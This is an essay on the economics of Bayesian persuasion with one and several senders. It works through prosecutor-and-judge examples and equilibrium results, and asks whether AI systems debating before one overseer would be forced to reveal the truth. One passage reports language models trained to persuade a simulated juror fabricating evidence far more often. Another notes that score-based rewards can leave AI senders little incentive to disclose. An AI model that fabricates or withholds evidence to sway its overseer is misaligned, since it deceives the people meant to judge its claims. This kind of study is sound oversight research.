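# Does competition among persuaders force the truth out? Multi-sender persuasion and AI systems that advise one evaluator

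## Persuasion by one sender

In economics, the theory of persuasion is about people who try to influence a decision-maker's beliefs by choosing what evidence she will see. For example, a drug company chooses which trials to run before a regulator rules on its product, and a prosecutor chooses the witnesses and forensic tests. Much of the theory concerns one such party acting alone. Newer work asks whether competition between several parties with different aims, all supplying evidence to the same person, brings out facts that any one of them would have withheld. In artificial intelligence, the corresponding question is whether the truth must come out when several AI systems, each promoting a different verdict, submit evidence to one overseer.

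To understand what a second persuader changes, we first need to know how much one can achieve alone. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that a single persuader can have surprisingly large influence even over a decision-maker who is fully rational and knows exactly what the persuader is doing. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, applied this framework to language models, having one choose what to disclose and another play the audience.

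The *state* is the fact the decision-maker wants to know, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The *sender* chooses what evidence about the state to produce. The decision-maker, called the *receiver*, sees the evidence, updates her belief and acts. Her belief before seeing the evidence is the *prior*, which the sender shares, and her belief afterwards is the *posterior*. An *experiment* is a rule that gives the probability of each piece of evidence in each state. A blood test is an experiment because it comes back positive with one probability if the defendant is guilty and another if he is innocent. Economists usually call an experiment a signal, which is slightly misleading because it suggests a message that the sender can word as he likes.

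### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the model with a trial. The prosecutor and judge both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if her belief in guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts. This assumption matters little, because slightly stronger evidence would make her prefer conviction.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which investigation to run but must by law report whatever it finds.

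If the prosecutor runs no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs one that always finds the truth, she convicts the 30 percent who are guilty. He does better with a less accurate investigation that always incriminates the guilty but also incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so when the judge sees incriminating evidence, her posterior probability of guilt is 0.5 and she convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, although everyone knows that only 30 of the defendants are guilty.

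The table varies how often the investigation incriminates an innocent person, while the guilty always look guilty.

| Chance of incriminating an innocent defendant | Judge's belief in guilt after incriminating evidence | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always finds the truth) | 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 1/7 | 0.75 | 40% | 90% |
| 3/7 | 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| 4/7 | 0.43 | 0% | 70% |
| 1 (no information) | 0.3 | 0% | 70% |

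At 4/7, the evidence is too weak to convict on, and the prosecutor loses every case. At 3/7, he does as well as he can, and the judge gets 70 percent of her verdicts right, the same as if she had acquitted everybody without looking at any evidence. She gains nothing from the investigation, even though nobody lies to her, she knows how it works and why the prosecutor chose it, and she draws the correct conclusion from the evidence each time.

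The prosecutor's best investigation has two features that hold, with small qualifications, far beyond this example. First, when the judge acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent. If she ever acquitted a guilty defendant, the prosecutor could have won more convictions with a different investigation. Second, when she convicts, the evidence is only just enough to persuade her. If it were any stronger, he could have designed the investigation so that she also convicted a few more innocent people.

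### Why posteriors average to the prior

One might wonder why he cannot do better still, say by designing evidence that makes the judge lean towards guilt in every case. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on evidence, forbids it. For any piece of evidence *e*, the rule is

posterior of guilt after *e* = (probability of *e* if guilty × prior of guilt) ÷ (overall probability of *e*).

Multiplying both sides by the overall probability of *e* and summing over all the evidence the experiment might produce turns the left side into the average posterior. On the right, the probabilities of the evidence given guilt add up to 1, which leaves the prior. So the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior, and evidence that sometimes raises the judge's suspicion must sometimes lower it. In the trial, the judge's posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with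 probability 0.6, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the prior.

The judge can convict at most 60 percent of the time because her average posterior must equal the prior of 0.3. Each conviction requires a posterior of at least 0.5, so if she convicted more often, her average would exceed 0.3 even if she were certain of innocence in every other case.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved the converse: for any set of posteriors with weights that average to the prior, some experiment produces those posteriors with those weights. Averaging to the prior is therefore the only restriction. The probability that the experiment produces a given posterior in a given state is the probability the posterior assigns to that state, times the posterior's weight, divided by the state's prior probability. For the innocent defendant and the posterior of 0.5, this is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7, as in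 the example.

We can therefore ignore witnesses and blood tests and work with beliefs alone. The *outcome* is the probability distribution of the receiver's posteriors. The prosecutor's best outcome is a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4 and a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6. *Full revelation* is the outcome in which the receiver always ends up certain of the true state, which here means a posterior of 0 with probability 0.7 and a posterior of 1 with probability 0.3.

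### Reading the sender's gain off a curve

On a graph, the horizontal axis shows the judge's belief in guilt, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's expected payoff at each belief. A conviction is worth 1 to him and an acquittal 0, so his *payoff over beliefs* is a single step, at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher.

An experiment that leads to two posteriors corresponds to two points on the payoff curve. The sender's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those points, because the averaging rule fixes how often each posterior occurs. Full revelation uses the posteriors 0 and 1, and the line between them has a height of 0.3 at the prior of 0.3. The posteriors 0 and 0.5 give a steeper line with a height of 0.6 at the prior. No other line between two points on the curve is higher there.

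Repeating this for every possible prior traces out the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the payoff curve, a construction called *concavification*. (A concave curve never runs below a straight line between two of its own points.) The prosecutor's concave curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. The concave curve's height at the prior is the most that any experiment can earn the sender, so he gains from persuasion exactly when that height exceeds his payoff at the prior.

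The same comparison works after some evidence has come in, with the current posterior replacing the prior. Suppose the judge's posterior is 0.2. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 and the concave curve is at 0.4, so he would gain by revealing more. At 0.5 the two curves meet, and he has no reason to continue. A further test that established guilt or innocence for certain would lose him half of the convictions he gets at 0.5, though a defence attorney would want to run it. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) built their analysis of several senders on this comparison in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*.

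The shape of the payoff curve determines how much a lone sender reveals. He reveals everything if the curve bends upward throughout, so that every line between two of its points runs above it, and nothing if it bends downward throughout. If the curve is straight, his expected payoff is the same however much he reveals.

How far sender and receiver disagree is a poor guide to this shape. In another example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a lobbyist chooses what study to fund for a politician. The politician wants policy to equal the state, a number between 0 and 1, and so sets it at the state's expected value. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average, with weight α on the true state and 1 − α on a fixed policy above 1, which is more extreme than any state could justify. He loses the square of the distance between the actual policy and his preferred one. His payoff over beliefs is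 then (2α − 1) times the square of the expected state, plus terms whose average no study can change. If α is above 1/2, the curve bends upward and he funds a study that reveals everything; if α is below 1/2, he funds none. His choice therefore depends on how strongly his preferred policy responds to the state, which α measures. How extreme the fixed policy is makes no difference, because no study changes the average loss it causes him.

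### The commitment assumption

All of this assumes that the sender fixes the experiment before seeing its result, that the receiver knows which experiment he ran, and that the result reaches her undistorted. Economists call this assumption *commitment*.

Commitment helps the sender. A prosecutor whose investigation has just cleared the defendant would want to report the opposite. If he could, he would report incriminating evidence in every case, so the judge would learn nothing from his reports and would acquit everyone. His conviction rate would fall from 60 percent to zero. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender's gain in their model is at least as large as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior, so their figures are upper bounds on what a single sender can achieve against a rational receiver.

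They defend the assumption with cases where outside rules enforce it. In *Brady v. Maryland* the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. The assumption can also be relaxed. The set of possible outcomes stays the same if the sender sees the result privately and can withhold parts of it, provided that whatever he does state is verifiable, because a judge who knows which test the sender ran can treat silence as bad news.

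AI systems that try to persuade may also invent evidence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models as prosecutors and rewarded them only for shifting a simulated juror's belief. Fabrications per game rose to more than four times their earlier level.

### Comparing outcomes, and equilibrium

To say that competition brings out "more" information, we need a way to rank outcomes, and the standard one comes from statistics. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) adopted a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is *more informative* than another if a decision-maker can attain with the first any result she can attain with the second, in every decision problem and whatever her preferences.

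An experiment can also be called more informative than another if adding noise to its results can reproduce the other's. A prosecutor with a perfect investigation could reproduce the one he prefers by relabelling three in seven of the innocent, chosen at random, as incriminated. Blackwell showed that whenever such imitation is possible, the first experiment is better for every decision-maker, and he proved the converse for two states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) treats the equivalence of the two definitions more generally, without restricting experiments to a finite number of results.

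Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked by how informative they are. Suppose one test yields a DNA match for half of the guilty and never for the innocent, while another yields an alibi for half of the innocent and never for the guilty. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, the first test moves it to 1 or about 0.18, and the second moves it to 0 or about 0.46. A judge who convicts at 0.5 can use only the first test, because the second never raises the probability that high. But an official who suspends anyone whose probability of guilt is above 0.1 can use only the second, because he would suspend everyone after either result of the first. Full revelation is still more informative than every other outcome.

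Blackwell also showed that an experiment ranked as more informative gives an equal or higher average for every convex function of beliefs (one whose curve bends upward or is straight). The receiver's best attainable payoff is always convex, so extra evidence never hurts her on average. A sender's payoff often isn't, which creates the conflict between them.

With one sender, predicting the outcome means finding his best experiment. With several, each sender's best choice depends on what the others do, so economists look for a Nash equilibrium. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined it as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest testing for one by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all of them announced their strategies at the same time. For senders,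 an equilibrium is a set of experiments such that no sender gains by changing his own while the others keep theirs. A game can have many equilibria, some with far more informative outcomes than others. The truth *can* come out if at least one equilibrium fully reveals it, but it *must* come out only if all of them do.

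## Why two senders make full revelation possible but not certain

A long tradition in law and politics holds that competition between persuaders brings out the truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, cite freedom of the press, media ownership rules and adversarial trials as policies that this view has motivated. They asked whether the view holds when several senders each choose an experiment for the same receiver, and found that full revelation is always an equilibrium when there are two or more senders.

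This shows only that the truth can come out. The same game may have other equilibria in which the receiver learns much less, and ruling those out requires further conditions.

### How two experiments combine

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, the senders choose their experiments at the same time, each can run any experiment for free, and the receiver sees all the results. What she learns from two experiments depends on how accurate each one is and on whether their errors overlap. Suppose two prosecutors each run an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. If both investigations incriminate the same innocent people, the second adds nothing. If they incriminate entirely different innocent people, only the guilty are incriminated by both, so the judge always learns the truth.

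To keep track of such overlaps, Gentzkow and Kamenica suppose that each case comes with a random number between 0 and 1, which is independent of guilt and is the source of all the chance in the evidence. An experiment sorts the possible combinations of state and number into groups, and its result tells the receiver which group the case belongs to. One prosecutor's investigation might incriminate every guilty defendant, plus the innocent ones whose number is below 3/7. A colleague who uses the same cut-off duplicates his work. A colleague who incriminates the innocent ones whose number is above 4/7 picks out a different 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. A judge who sees both results knows that the case belongs to both groups, so adding an experiment can divide the groups further but never merge them.

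The model needs four strong assumptions. Every sender can run any experiment at no cost. He can also choose how far its errors coincide with those of the other senders' experiments. No sender has private information that his choice of experiment might reveal. And the receiver takes in all the evidence without effort, so no sender can hide a rival's findings among useless messages. Other features are only for convenience. The results still hold if there are several receivers, if the receiver has some information of her own, or if, as in the single-sender case, senders can withhold results but can also prove them.

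### Adding but not subtracting

The main results rest on a lemma about what one sender can do while the others keep their experiments fixed. He can produce any outcome at least as informative as the one the others produce without him, but no other outcome.

A sender can't make the receiver less informed, because she still sees everyone else's evidence. It is less obvious that he can add any information he likes. Suppose a prosecutor runs the usual investigation, and the judge convicts 60 of 100 defendants, of whom 30 are innocent. Another sender would like her to be 75 percent sure of guilt when she convicts, instead of 50 percent. He needs an experiment that clears 20 of those 30 innocent people, so that 30 of the remaining 40 defendants are guilty. He can do this by clearing the innocent defendants whose random number is between 1/7 and 3/7.

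The general proof does the same thing for any target outcome. If the target is more informative than the existing evidence, then adding noise to the target's results would reproduce that evidence. The sender works backwards from this noise. For each existing piece of evidence *e* and each target result *t*, he takes the part of *e* whose probability in each state is

(probability of *t* in that state) × (probability that the noise turns *t* into *e*).

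Summed over all the target results, these probabilities equal the probability of *e* in that state, so the parts together make up exactly *e*. The noise doesn't depend on the state, so each part favours one state over another just as strongly as *t* does. A receiver who sees that part therefore forms the same belief as if she had seen *t*.

This is a lot to require of a sender. In the example, he has to know which innocent people his rival's investigation wrongly incriminates and aim his own test at them. The lemma fails if senders pick their experiments at random, so Gentzkow and Kamenica consider only pure strategies, in which each sender settles on one experiment. They call a setting Blackwell-connected if every sender has the power the lemma describes.

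### Finding the equilibria

A sender has no reason to reveal more at beliefs where his payoff curve meets the concave curve drawn over it. Gentzkow and Kamenica call such beliefs *coincident*. Their central result is that, with two or more senders, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when every belief it produces is coincident for every sender.

To see why this condition is necessary, suppose the judge sometimes ends up with a belief that is not coincident for one of the senders. Some further experiment would then raise that sender's expected payoff at that belief. By the lemma, he can run it only when the judge holds that belief. He gains by doing so, which means the original outcome was not an equilibrium.

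Now suppose that every posterior in an outcome is coincident for every sender, and that all the senders run the same experiment, which produces that outcome. If one sender drops his experiment, nothing changes, because the others still supply the same evidence. If he adds to it, he splits some posteriors into several new ones that average to the old. His average payoff over the new posteriors is no higher than his payoff at the old one, because the old one was coincident. So he can't gain by revealing less or more.

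The second half of the argument needs at least two senders. A lone prosecutor would never choose full revelation, even though the beliefs 0 and 1 are coincident for him, because he can run a noisier investigation instead. If a colleague already reveals everything, running a noisier investigation makes no difference.

This makes equilibria easy to find. One can look at each sender's curve separately, mark the beliefs where he wouldn't reveal more, and keep the beliefs marked for every sender. One doesn't have to work out how each sender would respond to the others.

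It also follows that full revelation is an equilibrium. If the judge is certain of guilt, her later beliefs must average to 1, so each of them must be 1. No further evidence can change her belief, so no sender can gain by producing any, whatever they want. Certainty is therefore coincident for every sender.

The argument assumes little about the senders except that each can reveal everything by himself. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study senders who each see only part of the state, such as two sellers who each know only their own product's quality. Suppose that each product is independently good with probability 0.3, and that the buyer wants one good product and buys nothing if both are probably bad. If both sellers are truthful and the buyer tosses a coin between two good products, each seller makes a sale 25.5 percent of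 the time. If one seller instead advertises so that the buyer is only just willing to buy, as the prosecutor does with the judge, his product looks acceptable 60 percent of the time. He makes the sale whenever it looks acceptable and his rival's product is bad, which happens 42 percent of the time, so full revelation is not an equilibrium. His rival's honesty doesn't prevent this, because the rival has no evidence about his product. Teja and colleagues found that full revelation is an equilibrium in this setting only for some priors, unless the buyer commits in advance to a suitable rule for choosing between the sellers.

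### Two identical prosecutors

The example of two prosecutors who always want a conviction shows how weak the existence result is. Each prosecutor's payoff curve meets the concave curve at 0 and everywhere from 0.5 to 1. So any outcome is an equilibrium if its posteriors all lie in that set and average to the prior of 0.3.

In one such outcome, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty ends up at either 0 or 0.5, and she convicts 60 percent of defendants. Full revelation is another, with 30 percent convicted. There are also equilibria at every conviction rate in between. For instance, she may convict 40 percent of defendants and be 75 percent sure of guilt each time. If neither prosecutor investigates, her belief stays at 0.3 and either prosecutor would want to produce some evidence, so this is not an equilibrium.

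Both prosecutors would rather have a 60 percent conviction rate than a 30 percent one. If both run perfect investigations, neither can reach 60 percent alone, because the other's investigation already reveals the truth. But both could equally well run the 60 percent scheme, and then the second prosecutor doesn't help the judge.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that their model makes "a seemingly unappealing prediction": full revelation is an equilibrium even if all the senders have identical preferences and would most like to reveal nothing. They also observe that when one equilibrium is more informative than another, every sender likes the less informative one at least as well, because a sender who preferred the more informative one could have moved to it on his own. So it seems natural to expect a minimally informative equilibrium, one where no other equilibrium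 reveals strictly less. Their formal results don't depend on this expectation, and compare whole sets of equilibria instead.

*Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure* (Hu and Sobel, 2019) makes a more systematic case against the truthful equilibrium, describing full disclosure by two experts as "too good to be true". Hu and Sobel delete *weakly dominated* strategies, those for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. They then delete any that have become weakly dominated among the remaining strategies, and repeat until no weakly dominated strategies are left.

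We can try this on the prosecutors. Suppose each can run no investigation, or one that incriminates 3/7, 1/7 or none of the innocent defendants. Suppose also that the investigations are nested, so the 3/7 investigation incriminates every innocent defendant whom the 1/7 investigation does. The more accurate of the two prosecutors' investigations then determines the verdict. The table gives the number of convictions per 100 defendants.

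| One prosecutor's choice | Other runs nothing | Other runs 3/7 | Other runs 1/7 | Other runs perfect investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 3/7 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 1/7 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Perfect investigation | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Whatever his colleague does, a prosecutor does at least as well with the 3/7 investigation (the 60 percent scheme) as with any alternative, and sometimes better, so it is the only scheme left once weakly dominated ones are eliminated. Unless he is sure that his colleague will run the perfect investigation, a prosecutor who runs it himself risks losing convictions and gains nothing in return.

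Hu and Sobel (2022), in *Getting Permission*, prove the general result for a manager who can carry out a project only if at least one expert supports it, and who picks her favourite among the supported projects. If no expert is indifferent between two options, only the experts' favourite equilibrium survives, which is the manager's least favourite. The same mathematics applies to senders who choose from a finite list of experiments that can all be ranked from less to more informative.

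I think this argument is convincing in the prosecutor example, but it relies on the ranking of experiments. If the two prosecutors' noisy investigations incriminated different innocent people, together they would reveal the truth by accident. Hu and Sobel extend much of their analysis to experiments that can't all be ranked, but only under a condition on preferences that they consider restrictive for persuasion problems.

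It also matters that the senders choose simultaneously. If one prosecutor chose first and the other saw his choice, the first would run the 3/7 investigation and the second would add nothing. Li and Norman (2021) proved in *Sequential persuasion* that when senders move in turn, there is only one equilibrium outcome for almost all preferences, and that it is never more informative than the equilibria of the simultaneous game.

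Some computational evidence also suggests that two senders can settle on less than full revelation. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, trained neural networks to approximate the senders' payoffs in randomly generated games and then searched for stable combinations of experiments. With two senders, the combinations they found typically gave both a higher payoff than full revelation would. Their senders can't coordinate the noise in their experiments, so this is a different model, although full revelation is an equilibrium in it too whenever the receiver has a single best action in each state. They also checked only small changes to each sender's experiment, so a sender might still gain from a large one.

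### What more competition does

Gentzkow and Kamenica compare more and less competition in three ways: competition versus collusion, many senders versus few, and opposed versus similar aims. In each case, they find that more competition never makes the set of equilibrium outcomes less informative and tends to make it more informative.

Colluding senders might agree on any outcome where no change would make one of them better off without hurting another. Suppose such an outcome were more informative than some equilibrium. Any sender could have moved alone from the equilibrium to that outcome, so none of them prefers it. They must then all be indifferent, because if any sender preferred the equilibrium, switching to it would help that sender without hurting the others. Apart from such ties, competing senders never reveal less than colluding ones when the two outcomes can be ranked by informativeness.

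When a third sender joins two others, every posterior must be coincident for him as well. This requirement can eliminate equilibria but never create them, and full revelation always remains an equilibrium. Going from one sender to two is different because a lone sender picks his favourite outcome. That outcome can't be more informative than a two-sender equilibrium unless he is indifferent between them, because otherwise he would add the missing information himself when there are two senders.

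The value of a third sender depends on which equilibrium one expects. If two senders always reveal everything, a third adds nothing. If they settle on their own favourite equilibrium, a newcomer helps the receiver when the newcomer and the receiver both prefer some more informative outcome, as Hu and Sobel point out for their manager. A third prosecutor identical to the first two therefore changes nothing. The general result has exceptions outside this model. *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (Li and Norman, 2018) gives examples where an extra sender reduces information because the senders can't freely correlate their experiments, because they move in turn, or because they randomise.

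Gentzkow and Kamenica vary how far two senders' aims conflict by giving one the payoff *f* + *bg* and the other *f* − *bg*, where *f* is what they both want, *g* is what they disagree about, and *b* measures the strength of the disagreement. A belief is coincident only if every further experiment would lower the average of *f* by at least *b* times the size of the average change in *g*. Raising *b* makes this condition harder to satisfy, so the set of equilibria shrinks towards full revelation. When the senders' interests are completely opposed, full revelation is the only equilibrium, provided that their payoffs over beliefs are suitably nonlinear.

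Their example is the trial of a confessed terrorist. The judge doesn't know whether the CIA obtained the confession lawfully or by torture, and she convicts if she thinks it at least 50 percent likely that it was lawful. The prior probability that it was lawful is 0.3. A conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor and −1 to the defence attorney, but neither wants terrorist groups to learn about the CIA's methods from the trial. If *μ* is the believed probability that the confession was lawful, this shared concern adds *cμ*(1 − *μ*) to each attorney's payoff, which is highest when uncertainty is greatest. A larger *c* means that the attorneys' interests are more closely aligned.

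Neither attorney gains by revealing more when the belief is at most 1/2 − 1/√*c* or at least 1/2 + 1/√*c*. The table shows the implications for the least informative equilibrium.

| Shared concern *c* | Beliefs the judge can end up with | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 or 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 9 | at most 0.17, or at least 0.83 | 20% | 83% |
| 16 | at most 0.25, or at least 0.75 | 10% | 75% |
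| 25 | at most 0.3, or at least 0.7 | 0% | 70% |

When *c* = 16, each attorney would get 3.36 if they could agree to reveal nothing. But the prosecutor could do slightly better with an investigation that left the judge's belief in guilt at either 0.25 or 0.5. The defence attorney would respond with evidence that turned most of those borderline convictions into acquittals. In the least informative equilibrium, the prosecutor gets 3.1 and the defence attorney gets 2.9, so both do worse than if they had revealed nothing. The judge decides more cases correctly than she would with either attorney alone.

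These comparisons are weaker than they may sound. Gentzkow and Kamenica call one set of outcomes more informative than another only if, among other things, each outcome in the less informative set has a counterpart in the other that is at least as informative. With two or more senders, full revelation always meets this requirement, even if nobody expects the senders to choose it. Comparing only minimally informative equilibria is more useful. With more senders, or less aligned ones, each of these equilibria gives the receiver at least as high a payoff as any minimally informative equilibrium under less competition, if the two can be ranked.

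### When competition leaves the receiver worse off

Many outcomes can't be ranked, and in those cases an extra sender can hurt. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, the state has two parts, up or down and left or right, and all four combinations are equally likely. The receiver gets 1 for guessing up or down correctly and only 0.01 for guessing left or right correctly. On the second question she can instead answer "middle", which always gets her two thirds of 0.01. She answers "middle" unless she is more than two thirds sure of one side.

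Two senders have identical preferences. Each gets 1 if the receiver is right about whether the state is up or down and also answers "middle", and 0 otherwise. A lone sender would therefore tell her whether the state is up or down but leave her uncertain about left and right, giving her a payoff of about 1.007.

With two senders, there is also an equilibrium in which both reveal left or right and nothing about up or down. The receiver never answers "middle", so both senders get 0. Neither gains by changing his experiment, because he can't remove the information the other provides, and revealing more wouldn't raise his payoff. The receiver has to guess up or down at random, and her payoff is 0.51. All three would be better off with only one sender.

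Expecting a minimally informative equilibrium doesn't rule out the bad equilibrium, because every less informative outcome gives a sender some reason to reveal more. Ruling out weakly dominated strategies does rule it out. The bad equilibrium requires both senders to reveal left or right, which gives a sender 0 whatever the other does, while revealing only up or down gives a sender 1 if the other does the same or stays silent. The outcome a lone sender would choose is still an equilibrium with two senders, and so is full revelation, which would give the receiver 1.01.

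## Opposed interests and nonlinear payoffs

Equilibria that hide information survive when no sender gains by disclosing more. Two identical prosecutors can both stay with the scheme that convicts 60 percent of defendants, because neither wants the judge to know which defendants are innocent. A defence attorney would want the judge to know. When every gain for one sender is a loss for another, some sender will nearly always want to reveal whatever is still hidden.

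Gentzkow and Kamenica proved that full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome under two conditions. First, some group of the senders must be *zero-sum*, meaning that their payoffs add up to a constant in every state, whatever the receiver does. Second, at least one sender in that group must have a payoff over beliefs that is *nonlinear* between every pair of states. To check a pair, we rule out all other states and plot the sender's payoff as the belief moves from certainty of one state to certainty of the other. The payoff is nonlinear for that pair unless the plot is a single straight line. Like their other results, this one covers only senders who don't randomise.

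Senders outside the zero-sum group can have any preferences. For example, if a defence attorney joins the two identical prosecutors, he forms a zero-sum pair with either of them, and only the truthful equilibrium is left.

### Prosecutor against defence

Suppose a conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor and −1 to the defence attorney. As before, the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge convicts if her probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor alone would get 60 convictions out of 100 defendants. The defence attorney alone would produce no evidence, and the judge would acquit everyone. When the two compete, the judge learns the truth and convicts the 30 who are guilty.

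To see why, suppose the evidence from both sides sometimes leaves her uncertain. If she is going to acquit, the prosecutor can add an experiment that moves her belief to either 0 or 0.5. If she is going to convict, the defence attorney can add one that moves it to either 1 or just below 0.5, say 0.49. The table shows how much each would gain.

| Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict on that belief | Who would add evidence | Chance of conviction afterwards |
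|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Acquit | Prosecutor | 40% |
| 0.49 | Acquit | Prosecutor | 98% |
| 0.5 | Convict | Defence attorney | 2% |
| 0.8 | Convict | Defence attorney | 61% |

The prosecutor's favourite scheme leaves the judge with a probability of guilt of exactly 0.5 whenever she convicts, so the defence attorney can win nearly all of those cases with very weak evidence of innocence. But if he lowers her probability only to 0.49, the prosecutor will want to add a little evidence of guilt. At least one attorney can gain by adding evidence until the judge is certain.

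The attorneys couldn't escape this by colluding, since any agreement to withhold evidence would hurt one of them as much as it helped the other. The stakes don't have to be equal either. Ravindran and Cui (2022) point out in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* that if the receiver has only two possible actions and two senders prefer different ones, we can rescale their payoffs to be zero-sum, provided that they care only about the action. A prosecutor who gets a payoff of 10 from a conviction and one who gets 1 both want convictions to be as frequent as possible. With three or more actions, rescaling may not work, because two senders can rank the actions in opposite orders and still both like a compromise.

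### Why only certainty is stable

The general proof starts from the previous section's characterisation of equilibrium, in which no sender can raise his expected payoff by adding evidence at any belief the receiver sometimes holds. In a zero-sum group, the senders' gains and losses from new evidence add up to zero, so if nobody can gain, nobody can lose either. Every sender in the group must therefore be indifferent to any further experiment at such a belief.

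Such complete indifference is possible only if payoffs are linear in the belief. Suppose there are two states and a sender is indifferent to all further experiments when the belief is 0.4. If an experiment moves the belief to either 0 or some higher value *b*, his expected payoff is the height at 0.4 of the straight line joining the points on his payoff curve at 0 and *b*. Since he is indifferent, this line must meet the curve at 0.4. This holds for every *b* above 0.4, so the right-hand part of the curve lies on the line through its points at 0 and 0.4. By the same argument, with experiments that move the belief to either 1 or some lower value, the left-hand part lies on the line through the points at 0.4 and 1. The two lines are the same, so the entire curve is straight. If any sender in the group has a payoff curve with a bend or a jump, the receiver can't end up at 0.4 or any other uncertain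 belief.

With more than two states, suppose the receiver sometimes ends up thinking that both *A* and *B* are possible. A sender could reveal whether the state is one of these two and, if it is, give some information about which. If he is indifferent to every further experiment, that extra information can't change his expected payoff, so by the argument for two states his payoff is linear between *A* and *B*. If his payoff isn't linear between them, the receiver must always be able to rule out *A* or *B*. When this holds for every pair of states, she always learns the state.

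The argument also works if a different sender in the group has the nonlinear payoff for each pair of states. Ravindran and Cui state the condition in this weaker form and show that it is necessary as well as sufficient when all the senders belong to the zero-sum group. If every sender's payoff is linear between two states, there is an equilibrium in which the senders reveal everything except which of those two is true. The proof also covers senders who can't aim their evidence at a rival's errors, a case that needs a different argument.

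### Paying for a score

If a judge has a conviction threshold of 0.5, the attorneys' payoffs jump when her belief in guilt crosses it, making them nonlinear in that belief. The payoffs are linear if she instead reports a score equal to her belief, and one attorney gains that score while the other loses the same amount. She would report her belief if her loss were the squared distance between the score and the truth (1 for guilty, 0 for innocent).

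Because posteriors average to the prior, the average score is 0.3 whatever evidence the senders produce.

| Evidence | Average score | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| The scheme that leads to beliefs of 0 or 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Full revelation | 0.3 | 0 |

The senders are indifferent between the rows, although the receiver cares a great deal about which one she gets. Every outcome is therefore an equilibrium, including the one in which both senders stay silent. The receiver may learn nothing from them, even though their interests are completely opposed and each can find out the truth for free.

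The remedy is to change how the senders' earnings depend on the score. Suppose one sender earns the square of the score and the other loses the same amount. On average, the first earns 0.09 if both stay silent and 0.3 if the receiver learns the truth, so he reveals everything. The other would prefer that he stay silent but can't take the evidence away. The receiver learns the truth as long as either sender benefits from disclosure.

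Ravindran and Cui regard linear payoffs as a knife-edge case, and even a slight curve in the payoff does rule out silence. But the incentive to reveal the truth can be very small. If the first sender earns the score plus 1 percent of its square, he gains only 0.0021 by replacing silence with the truth. This is enough in the model because producing evidence subtracts nothing from his payoff. If a full investigation subtracted more than 0.0021, he wouldn't do it. A payoff that is very close to linear is therefore almost as bad in practice as an exactly linear one, which matters for overseers who reward AI systems according to a score.

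### A shared interest in secrecy

Real opponents usually agree about something. In the trial of the confessed terrorist, both attorneys want to keep the CIA's methods secret. Gentzkow and Kamenica derive the value of this secrecy by modelling a terrorist organisation that must decide how much of its training to devote to resisting torture. The organisation loses *μ*(1 − *μ*) on average because it doesn't know whether the confession was lawful. The attorneys value each unit of that loss at *c*, so secrecy is worth *cμ*(1 − *μ*) to them.

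New evidence reduces the average of *μ*(1 − *μ*) by exactly the variance of the new beliefs, so an attorney who reveals something loses *c* times that variance. Suppose the judge's belief is below 0.5 by a distance *d*, so that she will acquit. The prosecutor can run an experiment that has a small probability *p* of raising her belief to 0.5 and otherwise lowers it very slightly. This raises the probability of conviction by *p*. The variance is about *pd*², so he loses about *cpd*². He gains overall if *cd*² is less than 1, that is, if the belief is within 1/√*c* of 0.5. The defence attorney can do the same from above 0.5, so no belief within 1/√*c* of 0.5 can arise in equilibrium.

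When *c* = 16, this leaves only beliefs of at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. In the least informative equilibrium, the judge convicts 10 percent of the time, and a quarter of those convictions are wrong. If the prosecutor were the only sender, there would be twice as many convictions, and half of them would be wrong.

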